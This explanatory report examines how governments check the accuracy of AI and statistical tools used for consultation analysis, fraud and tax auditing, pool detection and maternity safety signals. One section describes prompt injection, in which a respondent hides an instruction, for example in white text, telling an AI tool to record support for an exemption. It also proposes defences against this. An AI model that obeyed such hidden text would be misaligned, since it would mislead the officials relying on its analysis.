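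For one question, Consult assigned 960 labels from a list of ten themes, and reviewers removed 148 of them. The theme Consult assigned most often accounted for 318 of the original labels, a third of the total, and 84 of those removed. If reviewers had read only the 318 responses with that label, they would have found 57% of the labels they eventually removed and corrected the order of the two leading themes.

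A small sample would have pointed to the problem. In 50 responses from each of the two most common themes, reviewers would typically have found about 13 wrong labels for the first theme and three for the second. It makes sense to start with themes that are both common and often wrong, rather than going by error rates alone. Labels for two less common themes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but together they accounted for only 24 errors.

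When one theme causes so many errors, its description may be ambiguous. Rewriting the description and rerunning the tool is then quicker than correcting responses one at a time. The Incubator for AI suggests mapping a sample of responses so that officials see such problems before they finalise the list of themes.

Missing labels are harder to locate. On the same question, reviewers added the second theme to 70 responses, nearly a third of all their additions, and checking only the responses already under that theme would have missed all 70. Responses labelled "No reason given" are among the best places to look. Across all the Scottish questions, reviewers reduced the label's use from 1,086 responses to 723, so in their view at least a third of Consult's uses of it were wrong.

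DSIT has announced that departments will use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. Officials will instead review the themes, and how Consult has sorted responses into them, on a dashboard that they can filter and search. Someone who opens a theme there can spot responses that don't belong, but won't see the ones that Consult wrongly left out. In the DWP study, three-quarters of all corrections added a theme that Consult had missed. Officials who browse only by theme would therefore mainly catch the less common kind of mistake, so the dashboard should also lead them to responses with no theme and to long answers with only one.

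## How are systems that watch continuously kept accurate?

Once a consultation closes, its responses stay the same, so a department can sample them, correct the totals and stop. Monitoring systems, however, keep receiving new benefit claims, tax returns and photographs, and one that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. The cases they look for are usually rare, and staff follow up only the alerts, as auditors do with Brazil's Alice system.

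### Why are most alerts wrong?

A benefits agency might receive a million claims a year, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. If its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine ones, it will raise 9,000 correct alerts and 49,500 false ones. Only about 15% of its 58,500 alerts would be correct.

The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. The table shows the same system with only the base rate changed.

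| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct alerts per million claims | False alerts per million claims | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

For half of the alerts to be right at a base rate of 1%, the system could wrongly flag only 0.9% of genuine claims.

A system can still be useful when most of its alerts are wrong. If staff investigated 58,500 claims at random, they would find about 585 frauds. By following the alerts, they would find 9,000, more than 15 times as many. Whether that justifies the false alerts depends on what happens to the person flagged. A false alert may take an official only a few seconds to dismiss after a glance at a photograph. But if the agency suspends payments after every alert, more than five people lose money they are owed for each fraud it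 stops.

### Why can't an agency count its own misses?

An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, lending and financial auditing.

A system trained on past investigations can miss what those investigations missed. For example, two towns might each have 50,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Investigators have always distrusted the first town, so they check 900 claims there and find nine frauds, but check only 100 in the second and find one. If developers treat every uninvestigated claim as genuine, their model will estimate that fraud is nine times as common in the first town. Investigators who rely on the model will then return to the first town, and the fraud they find there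 will seem to confirm its estimate.

Leaving the uninvestigated claims out of the training data would solve the problem in this example, because investigators found fraud in 1% of the claims they checked in each town. It would not help with a kind of fraud that nobody has looked for. Suppose 6,000 of the agency's 10,000 frauds involve hidden income and 4,000 involve invented tenancies, but investigators have only ever pursued hidden income. A model trained on their cases might catch 90% of the hidden-income frauds and 5% of the tenancy frauds. Tests on past cases would put its recall at 90%, but it would catch only 56% of all the frauds.

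Because staff investigate the alerts, an agency usually knows how many of them were right, but not how much it missed.

### What does random investigation cost?

The most direct remedy is to investigate some cases at random, whatever score the system gave them. An agency with time for 10,000 investigations would find about 1,540 frauds if it used them all on alerts from the system above. If it moved 1,000 of them to claims the system had not flagged, it would find about 1,385 frauds among the alerts and probably one among the unflagged claims. It would find about a tenth fewer frauds and investigate nearly a thousand honest people without any reason to suspect them. In return, it would learn roughly how much fraud it was missing, though a sample of that size could rule out only a large number of missed frauds.

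The cost may be lower in practice. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year for research, though the number has been falling. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, and the IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Because auditors had already examined every return in the data, the researchers knew what each method would have found.

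In each simulated year, a model chose 600 of more than 10,000 tax returns to audit and received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average amount of tax people had failed to report.

| How the returns were chosen | Extra tax found over nine years | Audits that changed nothing | Average bias of the estimate | Variation between runs (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
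| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted revenue | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted revenue, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Weighted lottery | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Choosing about 10% of audits at random reduced revenue by only 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About half of the random audits still found something, and they cut the bias of the estimate by more than half.

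The weighted lottery, called Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted revenue and gives the more promising groups a better chance of selection. The agency then weights the results by each return's chance of selection, as in design-based supervised learning. The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate would typically be off by about 25%. Counting both bias and variation, the typical error is about 19% when the agency chooses only the most promising returns and about 10% with the mixed approach.

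The mixed approach's apparent advantage is based on only 600 audits a year and might not hold with more. With 15,000 audits, the lottery's typical error would fall to about 5% if the same pattern held, while the bias of the other methods would not necessarily shrink. Henderson and colleagues also argue that estimates with no guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public policy uses, even if they happen to be close.

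### How does accuracy fall unnoticed?

*Drift* is a change in the data, or in what the data indicate, that makes a system less accurate over time. Incomes rise, forms change, and people find new ways to cheat, sometimes in response to the system itself. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) gives major changes in tax law as a reason to re-evaluate a model.

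Staff can fairly easily notice drift that causes more false alarms, because they see those alarms, but drift that causes more misses may leave no trace in the alerts. Suppose a new kind of fraud adds 5,000 fraudulent claims to the benefits agency's 10,000, and its system catches none of them. The system still raises about 58,000 alerts, and about 15% of them are right. The agency's records look the same as before, even though the share of fraud the system catches has fallen from 90% to 60%.

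Random checks would reveal the change. In a sample of 2,000 claims that the system had not flagged, investigators would typically find two frauds before the change and 13 after it.

Results can take a long time to arrive, however. The audits that the IRS closed in its 2023 financial year had taken more than a year on average for corporations and large partnerships. The model that screens individual returns finishes each tax year's returns before auditors have completed most of the resulting cases. In the meantime, an agency can watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts or the spread of risk scores, but these changes don't show whether the system has become less accurate.

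TIGTA cites federal guidance that agencies should decide in advance how much drift they will accept, and retrain any model that exceeds that limit. But if an agency retrains a model only on the results of the model's own alerts, the selective labels problem returns.

### Benefit advances in the UK

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for up to £60 million of that. A machine learning model scores requests before payment and refers the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses how well the model works and whether it treats groups fairly.

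Staff do not see the model's score or know that the model referred the case. DWP also sends them a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk. This lets DWP look for missed fraud and protects against anchoring, because staff can't assume that every case they review is suspicious.

DWP reports that requests the model rated high risk were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random comparison sample. It says the sample included high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembled all requests. If half the sample had come from each group, without any weighting, the ratio could not have exceeded two.

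The figure of 2.9 shows that the model is better than chance, but it is not an error rate. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the requests the model referred would be fraudulent, and if 10% were, 29% would be. The share of fraud the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers, so if it referred 10% of requests, it would catch 29% of the fraud. DWP does not publish the share of requests the model refers or the share of its referrals that are correct.

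It also counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, so the model's score improves even when they wrongly refuse a genuine claimant.

The fairness analysis compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then refused them the advance. A value of 2 means that people in a group were twice as likely to be referred, or refused, as those in the comparison group.

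| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
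| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is unreliable because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is clearer. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of the older group's referrals were correct. Wrong referrals were therefore more than 2.8 times as common among the older group's requests.

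DWP compares groups of claimants on how often the model refers them and how often those referrals are right. It treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, however far from 1 they are. The model passes this test for couples because both ratios are below 1. But it referred couples almost as often as single claimants, and those referrals were right only a quarter as often, which is a worse result than for people aged 55 to 65.

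Referrals were right about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but honest non-UK claimants were more than twice as likely to face a check as honest UK claimants. Whether fraud is really more common in non-UK nationals' requests cannot be determined from these figures, partly because they don't include the fraud the model misses among UK nationals. The random sample of low-risk requests could help settle this if it is large enough, but DWP has not published its results by group. DWP also could not test for differences by ethnicity or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions.

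A false alert does little direct harm to most honest claimants. Advances that staff approved after a referral typically arrived one day late. That figure excludes claimants whom staff wrongly refused, although they can apply again and the refusal does not end their main benefit claim.

DWP concluded it was reasonable to keep using the model but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiries into possible discrimination by nationality. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it sought assurances from DWP and took no further action.

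The model plays a small part in DWP's work against fraud. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimates that the model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022. The office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates that all of DWP's counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025.

### Tax audits in the United States

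The IRS estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $688 billion in tax on time for 2021, $542 billion of it because they understated what they owed. Its established scoring system for individual returns is trained on the random audits, which largely protects it from the selective labels problem. The agency judges its choice of returns mainly by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged.

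The newer AI models that TIGTA examined learn how the lines of current returns normally relate to one another and flag unusual combinations, without relying on past audits. They could therefore detect a kind of error that auditors have never looked for. But an unusual return may be correct, and only an audit can determine whether it is.

TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its models before using them but had no adequate process for checking whether they outperformed earlier methods in practice. One model has screened corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million since March 2021, yet the responsible division had no specific data on the resulting audits. TIGTA recommended using audit results to improve the models, including problems that auditors found but the model had not flagged. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Audit results would reveal some of the problems the models miss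 in audited returns, but none of those in returns the IRS does not audit.

How accurate another model, for choosing individual returns to audit, is judged to be depends on the aim. Pilot results suggested it would bring in more tax per hour of auditing but also have a higher no-change rate. For example, ten audits that found $100,000 in each of two returns would bring in $200,000 but disturb eight taxpayers for nothing, while ten that found $10,000 in each of eight returns would bring in $80,000 and disturb only two. The two aims don't always conflict. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, the method that found the most tax also had the lowest no-change rate. By May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model it piloted.

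Even the random audits are an imperfect benchmark, because auditors miss some unreported tax. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report for 2014 to 2016. According to GAO, adjusting for what auditors did not detect raises the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, the audits found only about half of the unreported tax, and some audits that left a tax bill unchanged should have raised it.

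False alerts burden compliant taxpayers, and may burden some groups more than others. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* describes a program that helps select returns claiming refundable tax credits, which can pay money even to people who owe no tax. Some of its risk scores vary by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The news site FedScoop reports that IRS research has found racial disparities in audits and named outdated models as one possible cause.

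The larger problem in 2026 is a shortage of audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025. But the agency opened 205,000 audits in its 2025 financial year, down from 335,000 the year before, according to the magazine Money. An official told GAO that the IRS might shelve one model because there may be no staff to audit the returns it flags, FedScoop reports. Fewer audits also leave the IRS with less data to train its remaining models and to notice when they drift.

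### Undeclared swimming pools in France

French property taxes are higher for homes with a pool, and some owners don't declare theirs. Since 2021, the tax authority's *Foncier innovant* programme has used AI to find pools in aerial photographs so that staff can identify those missing from the tax records. The parliamentary report *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025) describes the results.

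A trial in nine departments found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. The programme then expanded across mainland France, and by June 2023 the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners. It expected about €40 million in extra revenue for 2024.

More than 60% of the AI's detections are wrong. The tax authority chose to accept these false alarms because a stricter setting would have missed more undeclared pools. Staff check every detection before the authority contacts an owner. If the same error rate applied to the national campaign, finding 120,000 pools would have meant checking at least 300,000 detections. At half a minute each, that would take about 2,500 hours, a small effort compared with searching photographs of the whole country.

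Staff therefore do most of the extra work that false alarms create, but they can't settle every case from a photograph. A pool is taxable if it can't be moved without demolishing it. An aerial photograph may not show this, so staff often have to discuss it with the owner. Owners who owe tax can face a bill of up to four times the yearly amount, and some may have acted in good faith because a builder told them the pool would not be taxable.

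The programme also had a problem similar to drift when it moved to new places. In France's overseas departments, many blue rectangles are roofs. The authority delayed the launch there until late 2024, partly so that the algorithm could learn to tell them apart from pools.

The published results include no estimate of how many pools the AI misses. The authority could estimate this by having staff examine photographs of randomly chosen properties where the AI detected nothing. This would be cheaper than a random tax audit and would not disturb the owners. French tax enforcement in general has a similar gap. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit office, concluded that nobody can rigorously judge how well the state's efforts work without an estimate of total tax fraud or unpaid tax.

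The programme now also looks for undeclared buildings. By May 2025, it had finished this search in about a third of departments, and it was due to reach the last third in 2026. Pirès Beaune and Amiel considered it too early for a full verdict and asked the government to report to Parliament on the results.

### Safety signals from maternity units

England's Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) watches for an unusual number of stillbirths and newborn deaths. It uses a simple statistical method instead of machine learning, but has the same difficulty with rare events. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced its rollout to all the country's maternity services.

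MOSS counts stillbirths at term, meaning from about 37 weeks of pregnancy, and deaths within 28 days among babies born at term. For each unit it keeps a running total:

new total = previous total + number of deaths − *k*

NHS England's *Annex 4* sets *k*, the amount subtracted from the running total each month, at about 1.44 times the number of deaths expected from the national average. If a unit would normally have one death every two months, *k* is 0.72. A month without a death lowers the total by 0.72, and a month with two deaths raises it by 1.28. The total therefore tends to fall at a normal unit and rise at one where the death rate has doubled. Reaching one threshold triggers an amber signal, and reaching a higher one triggers a red signal.

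NHS England set its amber and red thresholds so that a unit with a normal death rate would reach amber by chance after 20 periods on average, and red after 100. It misreads these thresholds when it tells users that an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase in the death rate is real, and a red signal a 99% chance. How often a signal is right also depends on how many units really have a problem.

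If the periods are months, as the charts suggest, and the death rate has doubled at five of 100 units, the other 95 would produce about five false amber signals and one false red signal a month. Even if all five units with a problem signalled in the same month, only about half of the amber signals and 84% of the red ones would be correct.

A low threshold may still be sensible, because a false signal takes up staff time while a missed problem can lead to deaths. After a signal, the unit's leaders must check the safety of the labour ward within eight working days. If the signal is red, someone from outside the hospital trust that runs the unit must also review the check. But the unit's leaders choose that reviewer. If they overlook a real problem, the signal will look like a false alarm.

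The published evaluation is limited. NHS England reports that, on past data, MOSS would have raised signals at units with known failings. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many signals MOSS would have raised at safe units, or whether it would have missed undiscovered failings. NHS England has promised a public report twice a year, and planned to add a type of brain injury at birth to the data in 2026.

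NHS England developed MOSS after an inquiry into failures at East Kent's maternity services. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026) reports that an independent review of stillbirths there between June 2025 and March 2026 found that eight babies might have survived with better care. Seven more stillbirths followed. MOSS could have counted only some of these deaths, because NHS England was still introducing it in December 2025 and some may have occurred before term. The dates of any signals at East Kent would show whether MOSS gave a warning in time for staff to act.

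## Can the people being analysed distort the result?

Labelling errors and drift are usually unintentional, but some people have a reason to influence what a tool counts. Even when the tool reads their submissions correctly, the results can mislead officials.

### The 2023 vaping consultation

In October 2023, the UK government consulted on plans to phase out smoking and reduce vaping among young people. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them (76%), and analysed only the other 27,921. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the data in the rejected responses did not fit the route a person completing the form by hand would have followed. Many were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

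Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more details through a freedom of information request. They published their study in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). None of the flagged responses contained written comments, and all but two answered only three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus* notes that the consultation had 71 questions. Over 99.9% of the three-question responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and about as many listed social media as where the respondent had heard of the consultation.

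| Restrictions on disposable vapes | Counting every response | Without the flagged responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | About 18% | 79.6% |
| Oppose | 81.3% | 18.0% |

The 18% support in the first column is an estimate. The published percentages imply that about 26,800 of the unflagged respondents answered this question, and about 21,400 of them supported restrictions.

The bots left the comment boxes empty, so they would not have affected an analysis of themes. They distorted a count of ticked boxes, which can be done without AI. A report could therefore have combined an accurate list of themes with a badly wrong headline figure.

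Maani and Gilmore could not verify DHSC's judgement because the department released the content of the flagged responses but withheld the technical data about how they arrived, citing exemptions in freedom of information law. The content alone makes the judgement plausible, since 90,000 people are unlikely to have skipped the same 68 questions by chance. A campaign that directed real people to one question could produce a similar pattern, but would not explain data that didn't fit the form.

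Nobody has established who sent the responses. The researchers consider them consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns, but other businesses also had money at stake. Of the respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered the question about restricting disposable vapes, 64% supported restrictions. Press reports described the senders as AI bots, but the researchers do not say what technology was used. A simple script can tick three boxes, so the senders may not have needed AI.

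DHSC said its controls "worked effectively in this case". They caught a large, crude attack, but that doesn't show how many better-disguised fakes remain among the 27,921 responses. On disposable vapes, about 16,500 undetected fakes would have brought the two sides level. Other questions were much closer. On whether limits on vape flavours should also cover nicotine-free liquids, 47.2% said no and 40.9% said yes, a gap of fewer than 1,800 responses. A department could test its screening with planted fake responses, as it can test reviewers with planted errors.

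### When AI writes the submission

In 2026, the European Commission asked for views on stricter tobacco rules and received more than 80,000 responses. Nearly all such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that about 30% appeared to be AI-written, rising to 71% among responses from the Netherlands. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the French campaign group the National Committee Against Smoking, gives an overall figure of 35% from the same investigation.

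The investigators traced most of these texts to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris. Customers could open it by scanning a code on posters in tobacco shops. The tool asked them a few questions, then wrote a first-person response for them to send to the Commission. The National Committee Against Smoking reports that it offered 11 "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. The Committee adds that at least 50 responses contained objections to stricter rules that came from the tool and not from the customer's choices.

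Philip Morris denied steering the responses and said the AI only made them readable. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, quotes the company as being "committed to facilitating participation". Synhaeve (2026), in the Dutch parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, argued that such tools turn citizens into a channel for a company's position, and said that British American Tobacco used a similar one. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising.

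These responses differ from those in the vaping consultation because a person apparently chose to send each one. An AI detector can't show whether that person sincerely held the view. Someone who struggles with writing, or is writing in a second language, may use AI to express their own opinion. A paid writer can also type a false personal story by hand, and a detector that works correctly wouldn't flag it.

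As with fraud alerts, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when AI-written responses are rare. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 2% of its flags will be wrong when AI wrote a third of the responses, but about half will be wrong when it wrote one in 100. A detector can help show that a consultation has attracted an unusual amount of AI writing, but a department that deleted every flagged response would discard some that people wrote themselves.

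Other checks have drawbacks too. Limits on responses from one internet address can block people who share a connection, and puzzles meant to stop bots can deter people with disabilities. *Bot Mutiny* reports that Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos said every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a warning from Maani and Gilmore that organisations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk. Chappell's *What the bot?* describes a case in city planning, where AI bots posed as participants in a survey for a report on the future of Perth, Australia.

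### Campaigns by real people

Organised campaigns are much older than language models. When the UK consulted on plain cigarette packaging, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Campaigns also supplied most of the responses to the Independent Water Commission.

If a campaign's supporters all send the same letter, software can group the copies, and an official can read one and record how many people sent it. AI makes this harder because a campaign can give each supporter a differently worded version of the same argument. A tool such as Consult would then assign the right theme to each letter, but officials might think a thousand people had raised the point independently when a campaign had prompted them.

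Campaigners can also change the question people answer. During DWP's consultation on health and disability benefits, a campaign website collected answers to three questions, including what impact "losing PIP" would have on the respondent or someone they cared for. PIP, or Personal Independence Payment, helps with the extra costs of disability. Because this question is about a loss, it will produce more accounts of hardship than a neutral question about reform. Those accounts may all be true, but adding them to the answers to DWP's own questions would make the totals hard to interpret.

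The Incubator for AI had Consult map the campaign responses separately, and people checked a separate sample of the results. This kept the campaign from affecting the accuracy scores for the main consultation. The evaluation doesn't report how much weight DWP gave the campaign in its decisions.

Some people respond to a consultation more than once, which is different from several people sending the same text. The Scottish Government's *Vaping products* reports that five people submitted more than one response to a 2022 consultation on vaping advertisements, and that the analysts kept only the latest from each. That rule works only if people identify themselves honestly.

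### Should officials count people or weigh arguments?

One view is that every genuine response, including a copied letter, should count equally. Someone who signs a letter usually agrees with it, and may not have the time or confidence to write one. Officials who discount copied letters give more influence to companies and charities that employ professional writers. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* similarly defends respondents. An EU consultation on nicotine taxes drew 18,480 responses, mostly from consumers who opposed the plan. An analysis alleged that thousands of them used terms coined by the tobacco industry. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of fakery, because people who use a product often pick up its makers' words.

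The opposing view is that a consultation gathers evidence and arguments, which officials should judge on their merits. If one shopkeeper explains why a rule is impossible to follow, the point is no stronger when 10,000 people repeat it. The Department for Transport leans towards this view, noting that a more common theme isn't necessarily more influential in a policy decision. But weighing arguments gives officials more discretion than counting responses does. They may find arguments they already agree with more convincing, and they can more easily ignore widespread opposition.

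Counting responses and searching them for new evidence are vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Thousands of fake responses can overturn a count, but they add nothing to an argument that officials have already considered. A single convincing but invented fact or personal experience could mislead officials who are looking for new evidence, and might even appear among the CAT's "golden insights", though it would barely affect a count. Officials should check the facts behind such a point before relying on it, even if the response looks genuine.

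Governments sometimes weigh responses by their source as well. In the vaping consultation, 307 respondents declared links to the tobacco industry. The UK government summarised their views but disregarded them when deciding policy, because an international treaty requires it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. This safeguard depends on respondents declaring their links, and someone who sent a text written by a company's AI tool might not think they had any.

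### Why respondents can't stand for the public

Even if every response is genuine and the tool labels them all correctly, the percentages describe only the people who chose to respond. Suppose 30% of a city's million adults oppose a bus lane and the other 70% support it. If 2% of opponents and 0.5% of supporters respond, the council will receive 6,000 responses against the lane and 3,500 in favour. It could accurately report that 63% of respondents oppose the lane, although only 30% of adults do.

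More responses would not solve this, because if twice as many people on each side responded, the result would still be 63%. The statistical corrections for labelling errors would not help either, because they only estimate what the respondents wrote. To correct for who responded, the council would need to know how likely each side was to take part, which it can't learn from the responses.

The individuals who responded to the vaping consultation were not representative of the population. Nearly half were aged 35 to 54, compared with about a quarter of the population. Only 248 were under 18, although much of the consultation was about vaping by young people. Analysts can give underrepresented age groups more weight, but this assumes that the few teenagers who responded think like those who didn't, and people of any age are more likely to respond if they have strong opinions.

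A department that wants to know what the public thinks should commission a representative survey of the population. The UK government cited polling alongside the vaping consultation, including a finding that 75% of adults in Great Britain supported banning sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging. The consultation could then show what reasons people gave and what problems the proposals might cause.

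### Instructions aimed at the AI

A respondent can also try to manipulate the tool directly. A language model receives the department's instructions and the respondent's words together as text, and may follow part of the response as if it were an instruction. Exploiting this is called *prompt injection*. For example, a company could add a sentence telling any AI system to record strong support for an exemption. In an uploaded document, the sentence could be in white letters on a white page, so that an official would not see it.

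Older methods are less exposed to manipulation. Topic modelling, which DHSC used for individuals' comments on vaping, doesn't follow instructions hidden in the comments, though repeated text can still swamp its results.

If a response contains an instruction to the LLM, the possible damage depends on the stage of the analysis. The CAT maps themes to each response separately, so the instruction should affect only that response's labels, and a majority vote helps if most of the models don't follow it. Theme generation is more exposed because the model reads responses in batches, so one response could influence which themes it draws from the others. Shuffling puts that response in a different batch each time but doesn't remove it. Officials who compare the themes with a random sample of responses might notice a theme that almost nobody raised, but would find it harder to notice one that the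 model had been told to leave out.

The CAT can flag irrelevant, incoherent or offensive responses, and the Department for Transport says that users can customise the categories. They could add one for text addressed to an AI system, though the model doing the flagging might follow instructions in that text. Ordinary software can separately check for hidden text by comparing the text in a file with what is visible on the page. A department could also insert harmless instructions into copies of real responses and see whether the labels change.

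### Adapting to a known rule

People who know what a monitoring system looks for can change their behaviour to avoid detection. Suppose an agency checks every claim for childcare costs above £1,000 a month, and 800 of 1,000 false claims exceed that limit. If 600 of those claimants learn about the limit and ask for £990 instead, the system catches only 200 false claims. Fraud appears to have fallen by three-quarters, but there are still 1,000 false claims.

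This differs from ordinary drift because people move towards whatever the system ignores. The agency could try to detect it by looking for an unusual number of claims just below £1,000, although honest claimants might also ask for slightly less to avoid a delay. It could also investigate a random sample of smaller claims, among which the number of false ones has risen from 200 to 800.

Keeping the rule secret slows this adaptation but makes the system harder for outsiders to check. DHSC has not disclosed exactly how it detected the bots, so Maani and Gilmore could not verify the results. Even DHSC's brief public description of its methods would help a careful sender, who could complete the whole form, vary the answers and use more internet addresses. People can also learn a secret rule by trying different claims and sharing which ones succeed.

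The government wants people to adapt in some ways. If French homeowners know that the tax authority searches aerial photographs for swimming pools, some will declare theirs without waiting for a letter. They have few other ways to respond, because the system looks for the pool itself, which is hard to hide. It is much easier to reduce a false claim from £1,010 to £990, so a rule that flags claims above £1,000 is likely to become less useful sooner.

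## What must a government test and publish before relying on such a tool?

Secrecy can make a detection rule harder to evade, but a department has little reason to hide how it sorts consultation responses. Yet of the main British, American and European rules on AI in government, only the British ones clearly require a department to describe such a tool publicly. None of the rules specifies how accurate the tool must be. Older laws on public consultation apply whatever tool a government uses, and may be more demanding.

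### The British transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, including who is responsible for each tool, how it works, how well it performs and what could go wrong. It became mandatory for UK government departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool, in a pilot or in full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly.

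The policy generally exempts models that support broad policymaking, but its examples of tools that need a record include a language model that summarises consultation responses for officials to use in their decisions. Consult and the CAT therefore both need records once departments start piloting them. The policy also exempts ad hoc use of assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, for example to summarise meetings. It is less clear whether that exemption covers an official who pastes a few hundred consultation responses into Copilot.

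The UK government's algorithmic transparency standard requires departments to disclose their tests of a tool but not to run any. Its guidance for completing the template, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), lets each team choose its own performance measures. A central team reviews each record before publication, but only for clear language and complete fields. The guidance states that this review is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself".

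Enforcement is mild. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments must publish a record or show how they plan to. Those seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must also explain how they are meeting this commitment, but admitting that they are not doesn't automatically lead to rejection.

### What Consult's record reveals and omits

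DSIT published Consult's record on 14 May 2025. It describes how a model adds background to the consultation question, then classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The model then lists themes from batches of responses that take the same side, merges the lists, and rewrites the themes in neutral language. The developers say they rejected BERTopic, an older topic-modelling tool, because its topics were hard to understand and it could not easily give one response several topics. Anyone can inspect Consult's code.

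The record is less helpful for judging whether the results are reliable. DSIT reports that Consult's themes are representative of the data, but it gives no score and tested theme generation only on responses that a model had written. Such responses may be too easy a test. The Department for Transport notes that in the study by Francis and colleagues, language models were much better at finding themes in synthetic responses than in human ones.

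The record also doesn't identify which version of the model DSIT tested. It names GPT-4o but gives the version as "2024-02-01", which is the version of the software interface that Consult uses to reach the model. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024 and later updated it several times.

Some of the record was out of date almost immediately. It describes Consult as "Pre-deployment", with a few test users, although DSIT announced the results of the tool's first live evaluation, in Scotland, at about the same time. The record omits those results and the later work for the Independent Water Commission. The guidance recommends reviewing records every few months, but the page's history shows no revision after publication.

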